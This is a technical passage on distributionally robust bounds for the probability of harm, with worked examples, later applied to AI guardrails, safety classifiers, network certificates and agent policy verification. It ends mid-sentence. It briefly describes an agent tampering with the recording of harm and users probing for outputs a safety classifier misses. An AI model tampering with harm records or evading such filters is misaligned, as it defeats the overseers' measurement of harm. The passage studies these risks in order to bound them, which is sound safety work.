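Two papers from April 2026 combine sampling error and Wasserstein shift for controllers, where designers often train in simulation and deploy on real hardware. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, start from PAC-Bayes theory. It bounds the average loss of a controller drawn at random from a distribution $G$, which the designer may choose after seeing the data. The price is a term that grows with the KL divergence of $G$ from a distribution $G_0$ fixed beforehand. Their bound on the average worst-case loss over all shifts up to $\rho$ is

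$$E_{K\sim G}\big[\hat{R}(K) + L(K)\rho\big] + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_{K\sim G}[\sigma(K)^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(G\|G_0) + \log(N/\eta)\big)}{N-1}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}(K)$ is the observed loss of controller $K$, $L(K)$ is its Lipschitz constant, and $\sigma(K)$ is a bound on how much its loss varies. As in the calculation with a fixed $\lambda$, the ambiguity set surrounds the true training distribution, so $\rho$ only has to cover the shift. For a linear system, $L(K)$ is the most that the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, so minimizing the bound favours controllers that amplify disturbances less.

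In a simulation with $\rho = 0.08$, Herceg and Antunes moved the mean of the disturbances after training. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was below the actual cost at every training size they tried, while the robust bound stayed above it. The robust controller also had a lower cost under the shift. However, they chose the shift to lie inside the radius, so the simulation confirms the theorem but does not show how to find $\rho$ for a real machine. The radius was also large relative to the disturbances. Each disturbance is a vector of 22 numbers, each with standard deviation 0.02, so its typical length is about 0.094, not much more than $\rho$.

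Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, bound a probability instead of a loss. They use sampled trajectories to estimate a reachable set, the region in which a system's state should stay at each moment, and failure means leaving it at any time. They fit the region to trajectories that an adversary may perturb by up to $R$. Let $u$ be their bound, at the chosen confidence, on the probability that some perturbation of this size pushes a new trajectory out. Under any shift of Wasserstein distance at most $\theta$, the probability of leaving the region is then at most

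$$u + \frac{\theta}{R}.$$

If no perturbation of size $R$ can push a trajectory out, the trajectory must move further than $R$ to leave. A total movement of $\theta$ can therefore move at most a fraction $\theta/R$ of the probability that far.

In simulations with 1,000 training trajectories and a shift of at most 0.0243, the observed failure rate stayed below the bound for all three region shapes tested. But the second term can easily dominate. If $R$ were 0.03, the size of the perturbations in the first simulation, the shift alone would add 0.81 to the bound. A larger $R$ reduces this term but requires a larger region, which is less useful for proving that the system avoids an obstacle.

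The same argument gives a bound for the test record without requiring a variance estimate. If $R$ is fixed in advance at 1.0, ten runs have margins below it, and the 95% binomial bound on their true share is 0.017. Adding $\theta/R = 0.01$ gives an upper probability of harm of 0.027. With $R = 0.5$, only the two harmful runs have margins below $R$, and the bound is $0.0063 + 2\theta$. This bound stays within a 1% tolerance for shifts of just under 0.002, about half the 0.004 calculated from the record without allowing for sampling error.

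## Choosing a decision under a worst-case limit on violations

The bounds so far apply to a system that is already built. Suppose the developer can still change a caution setting $b$ on the system in the test record. The setting adds $b$ to the safety margin of every run, including the two recorded as 0, but raising it makes the system slower. The developer therefore wants the smallest $b$ that keeps the upper probability of harm acceptable.

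Let $x$ be the decision and $H(x)$ the unsafe set, which may now depend on it. A chance constraint requires the probability of harm to be at most some limit, which this section calls $\varepsilon$. The distributionally robust version requires this under every distribution in the ambiguity set:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}} Q(Z\in H(x)) \le \varepsilon.$$

The developer minimizes cost over the decisions that satisfy this constraint. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ordinary constraint, which uses only the nominal distribution, already holds at $b = 0$ because the nominal harm probability is 0.002. The robust constraint may require more caution, depending on the ambiguity set.

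### A KL set makes the limit stricter

As explained earlier, a worst-case limit on harm over a KL set amounts to a stricter limit on the nominal probability, so the robust constraint is an ordinary chance constraint. Hu and Hong give the stricter limit as

$$\bar\varepsilon = \sup_{t>0}\frac{e^{-r}(1+t)^{\varepsilon}-1}{t}$$

and compute it by bisection. It is also the value of $p$ that solves the KL equation for a harm event when $q = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.0081$, the maximum is at $t \approx 4.04$, where the numerator is about 0.0081 and the ratio is 0.002. The test record just meets this limit without any extra caution.

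Hu and Hong warn that the limit can become extremely small when the radius is much larger than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.0016 at $r = 0.01$, 0.000025 at $r = 0.05$ and 0.00000017 at $r = 0.1$. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit at $r = 0.1$, a tester would need about 18 million runs with no harm.

Other ambiguity sets also give a stricter nominal limit, but they behave very differently when $\varepsilon$ is small. The sets below all give a nominal limit of about 0.002 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

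| Ambiguity set | Nominal limit for ε = 0.01 | Nominal limit for ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density ratio at most 5 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Pearson χ², radius 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.0081 | 0.002 | 0.0000001 |
| Total variation, radius 0.008 | 0.002 | impossible to meet |

A cap of $M$ on the density ratio, as in the dual form of CVaR, always divides the limit by $M$. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, therefore recommend it for small limits. They took 25 normal distributions with different means and standard deviations and, for each measure of difference, found the smallest set around a normal distribution that contained them all. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the nominal limit was 0.0049 with the ratio cap, 0.0003 with a χ² divergence, and 0 with KL, Hellinger distance and total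 variation. The cap requires the nominal distribution to have tails at least as heavy as those of every distribution the set has to cover.

The KL constraint is roughly as hard to solve as the ordinary one. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, a single linear condition with a normal nominal distribution gives a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle quickly, but more general cases are not convex.

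However, a KL set around a raw test record is a poor guide to how much caution to choose. At $r = 0.01$ the nominal limit is 0.0016, so at most one of the 1,000 runs may be harmful. Any positive $b$, however small, moves both harmful runs out of the unsafe set. The nominal harm probability is then 0, and so is the upper probability at every radius. A developer who wants to use no more caution than the limit requires would therefore choose a $b$ barely above 0, leaving those two runs just outside the unsafe set. Optimizing under a constraint tends to exploit weaknesses like this one.

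### The exact Wasserstein condition

A Wasserstein set does take account of those two runs. Let $m_1(x) \le m_2(x) \le \dots \le m_N(x)$ be the margins under decision $x$, in increasing order. As before, the upper probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when making a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the record harmful takes at least the whole movement budget of $\theta N$. The cheapest way to do that is to move the nearest runs, which costs the sum of the $\varepsilon N$ smallest margins. For $\theta > 0$ the robust constraint is therefore equivalent to

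$$\sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} m_i(x) \ge \theta N.$$

If $\varepsilon N$ is not a whole number, the sum includes the matching fraction of the next margin. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalence in their 2018 work on Wasserstein balls and point out that it fails at $\theta = 0$. Because the sum is never negative, the condition would hold at $\theta = 0$ for every decision, even one that made every run harmful.

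At $\theta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ten smallest margins in the test record must sum to at least 10. Two are 0 and eight are 0.5, so they sum to 4. The caution setting adds $10b$ to this sum, so the developer needs $b = 0.6$. This raises the margins to 0.6 for the two harmful runs and 1.1 for the eight near misses. Moving all ten into the unsafe set then uses 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 1.1 = 10, the whole budget.

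Dividing the condition by $\varepsilon N$ shows that the average margin in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs must be at least $\theta/\varepsilon$. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, 2018) states this as a limit on the CVaR of the negative margin. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) extends the result beyond linear safety conditions. The table applies the condition to the test record at $\theta = 0.01$.

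| Limit ε | Average margin required | Average margin at b = 0 | Caution needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Caution of 10 is five times the largest recorded margin, and many systems could not provide that much. A large radius also requires high caution. At a radius of 0.086, which covers sampling error in the distribution of margins, a 1% limit requires $b = 8.2$. It is more practical to choose $b$ with a radius that covers only the expected shift, and then test that setting on fresh runs to account for sampling error.

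These figures also depend on the assumption that $b$ changes only the margins. If users gave a more cautious system harder tasks, the old record would no longer describe its runs.

### Searching over many settings

With one setting, the developer can solve for $b$ by hand. With many settings, each decision may put the runs in a different order, so the developer needs a form of the condition that does not require sorting. The sum of the $\varepsilon N$ smallest margins equals the largest value of

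$$\varepsilon N t - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (t - m_i(x))^+$$

over all numbers $t$. For the test record at $b = 0.6$, taking $t = 1.1$ gives 11 − 2 × 0.5 = 10, as before.

Now suppose that harm occurs when a linear limit fails, meaning that $a(x)^\top z \ge h(x)$, where $a$ and $h$ are linear functions of the decision, possibly with constant terms. The margin of run $i$ is then

$$m_i(x) = \frac{(h(x)-a(x)^\top z_i)^+}{\|a(x)\|_*},$$

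where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distance. The positive part in the numerator makes the problem non-convex. Chen and colleagues replace it with a yes-or-no variable $q_i$ for each run:

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon N t - \textstyle\sum_i s_i &\ge \theta N \|a(x)\|_*,\\
h(x) - a(x)^\top z_i + M q_i &\ge t - s_i,\\
M(1-q_i) &\ge t - s_i,\\
q_i \in \{0,1\},\quad s_i &\ge 0.
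\end{aligned}$$

Here $M$ is a large constant that switches a condition off. Setting $q_i = 1$ counts run $i$ as harmful, with a margin of 0, however deep inside the unsafe set it is. Setting $q_i = 0$ uses its actual distance from the limit. The result is a mixed-integer conic program, or a mixed-integer linear program if the norm is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. Compared with an ordinary chance constraint, the robust version adds only $N+1$ continuous variables and $N$ constraints. Xie independently derived a similar program.

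### A conic constraint from means and variances

If the developer knows only the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the conditions, a single linear limit needs no yes-or-no variables. By Cantelli's bound, the upper probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ when the mean distance to the limit is at least $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. The constraint is therefore

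$$h(x) - a(x)^\top\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}a(x)\big\|_2,$$

which is a second-order cone constraint. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the multiplier is 9.95. If the distribution were known to be normal, 2.33 would be enough.

The margins in the test record have mean 1.944 and standard deviation 0.251. The caution setting raises the mean without changing the spread, so the developer needs $1.944 + b \ge 9.95 \times 0.251$, or $b = 0.55$. The closeness to the Wasserstein answer of 0.6 is a coincidence. Replacing the multiplier with 2.33 would give $b = 0$.

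### Approximations that stay on the safe side

The exact Wasserstein program can take too long to solve, so developers often use a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. The most common one requires the worst-case CVaR of the loss at level $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0, where the loss is the signed violation, positive inside the unsafe set and negative outside it. This is safe because violations cannot make up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases if the average loss over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.

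Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, show that under this approximation the sum of the smallest margins must still reach $\theta N$, but a run inside the unsafe set now counts with a negative margin equal to its depth. This is the same as setting every $q_i$ to 0 in the mixed-integer program, so the developer can no longer exempt any run. The resulting problem is convex. The approximation is exact if the best decision leaves no run in the record harmful, or if $\varepsilon \le 1/N$. Xie notes that it is also exact for a single constraint with a known mean and covariance.

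A few severe failures can greatly increase the caution needed to meet the limit. In the example so far, the two harmful runs were on the edge of the unsafe set. The table shows how much caution the developer would need if those runs were deeper inside it, again with $\theta = \varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Depth of the two harmful runs | Exact constraint | CVaR approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
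| 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.6 |

The exact program accepts the two runs as violations and moves the near misses to a margin of 1.25, where making all eight harmful uses up the budget. The CVaR approximation must also offset the depth of the two failures, so the caution it requires grows without limit as they get deeper. If the system allowed a caution of at most 1.5, a depth of 5 would leave the developer with no acceptable setting under CVaR, although a caution of 0.75 satisfies the actual constraint.

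When a system has several safety limits, the developer can instead use the Bonferroni approximation, which divides $\varepsilon$ among the limits and applies a separate chance constraint to each. The sum rule for upper probabilities then implies that the probability of violating at least one limit is at most $\varepsilon$. If uncertainty affects only the constant term of each limit, each constraint becomes a linear inequality whose constant the developer can compute in advance.

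This approximation is too conservative when the same runs violate several limits. Suppose 0.8% of runs violate both of two limits and no other runs violate either. The probability of harm is then 0.008, which is below 0.01, but the approximation rejects the decision because each limit needs a share of at least 0.008 and the shares can add up to at most 0.01. Each constraint also allows for the full Wasserstein radius separately. If two limits both had exactly the margins in the test record, an equal split would give each a share of 0.005 and require $b = 1.7$ instead of 0.6.

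Chen and colleagues (2022) prove that neither approximation is always better than the other. They construct one problem in which CVaR becomes infeasible while Bonferroni is exact, and another in which the reverse happens. Both results hold with probability approaching 1 as the record grows and the radius shrinks, so collecting more data does not prevent these failures. Choosing the best shares for Bonferroni, or the best weights for combining several limits in a CVaR constraint, is a non-convex problem.

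A third method, ALSO-X, relies on the fact that a fixed decision is easy to check. Given an upper limit on the objective, it finds the decision with the smallest worst-case expected violation and tests whether that decision meets the exact chance constraint. It lowers the limit after a success and raises it after a failure. The decision it returns satisfies the constraint but can be far from optimal. A developer can apply the same test to a decision from any source by sorting its margins and adding up the smallest $\varepsilon N$ of them.

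### How long the exact solution takes

Finding the best decision is much harder than checking one. Hota and colleagues cite a proof that the Wasserstein problem is strongly NP-hard even for linear limits, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Problems with ordinary chance constraints are also NP-hard in general, so robustness is not the only source of the difficulty.

In 2018 Chen and colleagues measured solution times on a transport problem in which five factories must meet uncertain demand at all distribution centres with probability at least 0.9. They tried ten radii, from 0.001 up to the point where no plan was feasible. The times are medians for 50 distribution centres.

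| Demand samples | Ordinary constraint | Smallest radius | Second radius | Fifth radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 15.8 s | 166.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| 100 | 1,293 s | over 1 hour | 20.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 150 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 325 s | 191 s |

The robust problem is easier to solve than the ordinary one, except at the smallest radius. As the radius grows, there are fewer ways to choose which samples a plan may fail, and the set of feasible plans becomes closer to convex. The number of samples affects the difficulty far more than the number of distribution centres does.

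Later formulations are faster to solve when uncertainty affects only the constant terms of the limits, as demand does in the transport problem. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Right-Hand Side Uncertainty under Wasserstein Ambiguity* reports solving such problems with thousands of samples in seconds, whereas earlier methods handled hundreds.

A developer may not need proof that a decision is the cheapest. Chen and colleagues chose the radius by cross-validation and stopped the solver after two minutes on problems with 20 distribution centres and 100 to 1,000 samples. With fewer than 800 samples, plans from the ordinary constraint far exceeded the 10% limit on new data. The robust plans stayed close to the limit and typically cost less than 2% more. They could still exceed the limit, though, because a radius chosen by cross-validation carries no guarantee.

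### When to limit severity instead

A chance constraint ignores how severe each harm is. Suppose one setting causes harm of severity 1,000 in 0.9% of runs, and another causes harm of severity 1 in 1.1% of runs. A 1% limit allows the first and rules out the second, although the average harm per run is 9 for the first and 0.011 for the second. Hota and colleagues note that, in general, chance constraints allow arbitrarily large violations within the permitted fraction, whereas a CVaR constraint limits their expected size.

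CVaR can therefore be the better constraint because of the same behaviour that makes it a poor approximation to a chance constraint. If a run at depth 20 does far more damage than one at the edge, the developer should not be able to ignore it, and the extra caution in the CVaR column helps avoid serious harm. That caution is wasted if depth is a poor guide to damage. A limit on the ordinary expected loss is weaker than one on CVaR, because many harmless runs can offset a few terrible ones. An expected-loss limit suits costs that the developer can add up and pay for, such as refunds or repairs. A probability limit remains the better choice when all harms are about equally bad, or when nobody can defensibly quantify their severity.

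Worst-case limits on expected loss are often easier to compute too. Over a KL set, Hu and Hong reduce such a limit to a single constraint that is convex whenever the loss is convex in the decision. They also connect it to chance constraints. If the worst-case expected violation over a KL set of radius $r$ is at most 0, the nominal probability of a violation is at most $e^{-r}$. This is because conditioning the nominal distribution on a violation that has probability $p$ gives a distribution with divergence $\log(1/p)$ from the nominal one and a positive expected violation, so it must lie outside the set. A 1% limit on the probability of a violation therefore corresponds to a radius of about 4.6. At $r = 0.01$, the same argument only guarantees that violations occur in at most 99% of runs.

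*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) gives a method for minimizing the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein set when the decision must also satisfy complicated constraints, such as routing all the traffic in a road network. The method replaces the search for the worst outcome near each data point with a smooth average over random nearby outcomes, weighted towards high losses. It then improves the decision in small steps, each of which only requires minimizing a linear function over the permitted decisions. The loss must be smooth and convex, so the method cannot handle a harm indicator or a chance constraint directly. The smooth average can also be lower than the worst case it replaces, so a developer who wants a bound should recompute the exact upper expectation for the final decision.

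## Applying the bounds to AI systems

The test record states whether each run was harmful and how far it was from harm. Developers of AI systems rarely start with both pieces of information. A robot arm may have a measurable clearance and a good simulator, but there is no obvious way to measure how far an agent that edits files and sends email is from harm, and people may disagree about which of its runs were harmful.

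### A neighbourhood of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its approach has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a harm bound, the world model supplies the nominal distribution and the specification supplies the unsafe set.

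The verifier's result applies to the world model, which may be wrong. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a set of world models, so a developer can use an ambiguity set containing every model within some radius of the best one. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. A system that the verifier proves safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

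Total variation distance makes this precise. Suppose that at every step, whatever happened before, the true distribution of the next state is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's. We can then pair real runs with simulated ones so that they agree at each step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They agree throughout with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so

$$\overline{P}(H) \le P(H) + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

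With a nominal harm probability of 0.002 and a per-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.012 for a task of 100 steps and 0.097 for one of 1,000 steps. On a long task, a small error per step can therefore account for almost all of the bound.

KL divergences add up over steps, so a divergence of at most 0.0001 per step gives at most 0.01 over 100 steps. The upper probability of harm is then 0.011, the same as for the test record.

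Wasserstein errors can shrink or grow from one step to the next. Suppose one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, and each step adds an error of at most $\theta$. After $n$ steps, the distance between the true and modelled distributions of the state is at most $\theta(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1})$. With $\theta = 0.0001$ and 100 steps, this bound is about 0.001 for $L = 0.9$, 0.01 for $L = 1$ and 14 for $L = 1.1$. A Wasserstein neighbourhood therefore works well for a stable controller but badly for a system that amplifies small disturbances.

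People are harder to model than machines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include a list of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. This avoids assigning probabilities to what people do, but if even one behaviour on the list makes harm certain, the upper probability of harm is 1. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest combining strict models of engineered parts with looser models of social ones.

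The paper is a proposal, and it states that some of the applications it describes have not been built yet. Using an ambiguity set still requires a good world model. The set replaces the claim that the model is right with the claim that the model's error is at most $\varepsilon$, and someone still has to justify that bound.

### A maximum over plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of hypotheses about the world instead of a radius around one model. Each hypothesis predicts the data and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The aim is a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm under the unknown true hypothesis could be too high.

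The analogy is a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the members are equally credible, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is an upper bound on the true probability. In practice, some theories fit the data much better than others, so the guardrail takes the maximum only over those that remain plausible.

To define this set, number the hypotheses in decreasing order of posterior probability given the data $D$, and choose a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The set keeps hypothesis $i$ if

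$$P(i \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{j \le i} P(j \mid D).$$

Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the set contains the true hypothesis at all times. The highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set assigns to an action is then an upper bound on the true probability. The data need not be independent, and the developer can check the bound after each observation without correcting for repeated checks.

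The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability. Under the true hypothesis, this quantity never increases on average, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis stays above $\delta P(i^*)$, and hence above $\alpha$. The sum in the condition is at most 1, so the set keeps the true hypothesis.

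Suppose a tester considers three hypotheses about the system in the test record, with equal prior probabilities.

| Harm probability per run | Prior | Posterior after 2 harms in 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1/3 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 1/3 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 1/3 | 0.000001 |

For $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0167. At $\alpha = 0.016$, the set contains the first two hypotheses, and the bound is 0.005. Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, which is the largest product of a hypothesis's harm probability and its posterior probability, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$. In this example, the weaker bound is 0.094.

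Another result for independent data does not require choosing $\alpha$. After enough observations, the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability predicts at least as much harm as the true one. However, the theorem doesn't give the required number of observations, so a developer cannot tell when the bound has become valid.

The guarantee requires a more restrictive guardrail when there are many hypotheses. In one experiment, an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The rewards depend on an unknown vector of ten zeros and ones, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. There are 1,024 possible vectors with equal prior probabilities, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little.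 With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average of the harm probability and had no such guarantee.

The experiment also included a guardrail that was given the true harm probability of each action. It still allowed frequent deaths when the limit was 0.1 per action, because 25 actions that each carry that risk have a 0.93 probability of causing at least one explosion. A guardrail that checks single actions needs a much lower limit than its developer wants for a whole task.

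### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with positive prior probability. Otherwise, more data may not help. Suppose the true harm probability in the example is 0.008. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis from which the truth has the smallest KL divergence. Here that hypothesis is 0.005, with a divergence of 0.0008, compared with 0.0047 for 0.02 and 0.0097 for 0.001. After a million runs, the tester would be almost certain of 0.005 and would report a bound that is too low.

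Placing a ball around each plausible hypothesis can correct a bound that is too low. With a KL radius of 0.001, the ball around 0.005 contains harm probabilities up to 0.0085, so the bound covers the true value. With a radius of 0.0005, the ball only reaches 0.0074, and the bound is still too low. The true distribution no longer needs positive prior probability, but it must lie within the chosen radius of a hypothesis that remains in the set.

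This is a weaker assumption, but it is harder to check than it looks. A tester who can observe many independent runs may detect that none of the hypotheses fits, but can also use the binomial bound, which gives 0.0063 in this example without any hypotheses. Hypotheses are most useful for predicting harm from untried actions, and for those the test data provide little evidence about how large the radius should be.

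A ball also doesn't help when the recorded data leave out the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm. Their predictions agree until the recording fails, and the data then favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set until the failure with high probability, so the guardrail can reject a first attempt at tampering if the correct hypothesis counts tampering as harm. An ambiguity set built only on recorded outcomes would bound recorded harm but not actual harm.

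### Certificates for neural networks

For a neural network, the nominal distribution is usually the set of training or test inputs, and the ambiguity set allows those inputs to change. In 2018, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi used the Wasserstein dual formula to train networks with a certificate of this kind. They fixed the penalty $\lambda$, searched for the worst change to each input, and trained the network on the changed inputs. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, each search has a single peak that gradient methods can find. A large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small radius, so the certificate covers only small shifts.

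Another approach is to multiply the radius by a Lipschitz constant of the network, but a small constant is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives a valid constant, but ten layers that each at most double distances give a constant of 1,024. At a radius of 0.01, the certificate then adds about 10 to the expected loss, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

Gradient certificates give smaller numbers but no guarantee. As Chu points out, they approximate the worst-case loss only for very small radii and can be below it. The harm indicator is an extreme case because its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the edge of the unsafe set. A tester who applied the method anyway would report 0.002 for the test record at every radius, although the exact upper probability at $\theta = 0.01$ is 0.016.

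Chu's concave certificate gives 0.022 at that radius. The same theorem also gives a lower bound on the worst case, which shows how much a certificate might be overstating it. The lower bound comes from giving every run the same average movement of $\theta$. A run with margin $m$ can then become harmful with probability $\theta/m$, for a total of

$$0.002 + \frac{0.008 \times 0.01}{0.5} + \frac{0.040 \times 0.01}{1} + \frac{0.950 \times 0.01}{2} = 0.0073.$$

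For deep networks, Chu proposes a looser score that can be computed layer by layer, including for the attention layers in language models. On a regression task with real data, the score gave tighter certificates than the Lipschitz method.

A certificate for the network alone may not be enough. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state that the expected loss in deployment is at most

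$$R_P + \rho\, L_\ell L_f,$$

where $R_P$ is the expected loss under the training distribution, $\rho$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of inputs, and $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network. They assume covariate shift, under which only the mix of inputs changes.

This bound is false as stated. A predictor that calls every run safe is a counterexample if, as before, long tasks cause harm 2% of the time and short ones never do. The predictor's output never changes, so $L_f = 0$ and the claimed bound is $R_P$ for every shift. But if the share of long tasks rises from 10% to 30%, the error rate rises from 0.002 to 0.006. The proof compares the losses at two inputs but uses the label distribution at the first input for both.

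A correct version needs another constant. If the probability of any set of labels changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and the loss is between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

$$R_P + \rho\,(L_\ell L_f + K).$$

In the example, let the distance between a short task and a long one be 1. Then $\rho = 0.2$, $K = 0.02$, and the bound is 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is exactly right. But nobody can compute $K$ from the network's weights, because it is a fact about the world. The original formula does hold if each case keeps its label when its input changes, as when camera noise alters a photograph of a stop sign.

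Neural network verification can also supply the safety margins for a Wasserstein bound. A sound verifier computes an upper limit on how badly the network's output can violate a safety condition for any input in a given region. If that limit is at most 0, the whole region is safe. The largest radius the verifier can certify around an input is therefore a lower bound on that input's margin, which is what a valid harm bound needs.

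The certified radius may be much smaller than the true margin. Gokavarapu and colleagues note that exact verification can take time exponential in the number of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0. Faster methods enclose the graph of each unit's output against its input in a triangle. For inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output as high as 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. Such errors build up through the network and reduce the radius that can be certified. If a verifier certified only half of every margin in the test record, the upper probability of harm at $\theta = 0.01$ would be 0.026 instead of 0.016.

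### Limiting harmful outputs

Some methods leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) puts a chance constraint on each output. A second model, the safety classifier, labels candidate outputs as safe or unsafe. The system chooses among the candidates whose estimated probability of harm, given the label, is below a limit. If none qualifies, it uses a default such as braking or declining to answer.

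The estimate uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 5% of candidate answers are harmful, and the classifier labels 1% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones as safe. The probability that an answer labelled safe is harmful is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.90} \approx 0.0006.$$

The classifier's error rates may be too low because they come from labelled data that also influence its training. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues draw a ball around each of the classifier's numerical outputs and count how many labels could change within it. Suppose that up to 3% of harmful answers could receive the label "safe", and that at least 0.2% of harmful answers and 85% of harmless ones would keep that label. The bound is then $0.05 \times 0.03/(0.05 \times 0.002 + 0.95 \times 0.85) \approx 0.0019$, about three times the first estimate.

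The user must supply the 5% figure. If 20% of candidates were harmful in deployment, the bound would be 0.0088. Even that bound assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same (the label-shift assumption). A user who searches for harmful answers that the classifier misses would violate this assumption.

Using ten million labelled examples, the method achieved collision rates below one in 10,000 in a simulated navigation task, which none of the other methods did. At similar performance, it was up to 140 times safer than earlier methods in that task and three times safer in a chatbot test. The chatbot had 1.3 billion parameters and produced 16 candidate answers to each prompt.

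The chatbot's violations stayed below every limit tested, but another model supplied the harm labels, so the experiment shows control over that model's judgments. People might judge some answers differently. The theorem also requires a large enough ball, but in the navigation and chatbot tests Kim and colleagues shrank the radius in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. In $d$ dimensions, gaps between data points usually shrink only as $n^{-1/d}$, so a radius chosen this way may become too small. Their bound on the data needed for a given error rate grows exponentially with the input's dimension, which is very large for text.

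Training can include a safety limit too. *Beyond Average Safety* applies chance constraints to the fine-tuning of language models, as its subtitle indicates, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets aside part of the data for a final safety test. If the data are insufficient to confirm with the required confidence that the trained model meets its constraint, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The training method therefore follows the advice to use separate runs for choosing and testing. A limit for deployment would still need an allowance for distribution shift.

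### Policy violations by agents

An agent's run often involves several uncertain judgments, such as whether a file is confidential and whether a redaction tool removed everything it should have. Errors in these judgments may be related, because one unusual kind of personal data can cause several tools to fail at once. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a policy violation however the errors are related.

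In one example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. A leak occurs if B is confidential, or if A is confidential and the redaction fails.

The ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of these three facts with the stated probabilities. It is a moment set and a credal set. The redaction fails on a confidential file with probability at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. The worst case puts these failures in different runs from those where B is confidential, so the upper probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The lower probability is 0.2, because the redaction might fail only when A is not confidential. If the three facts were independent, the probability would be

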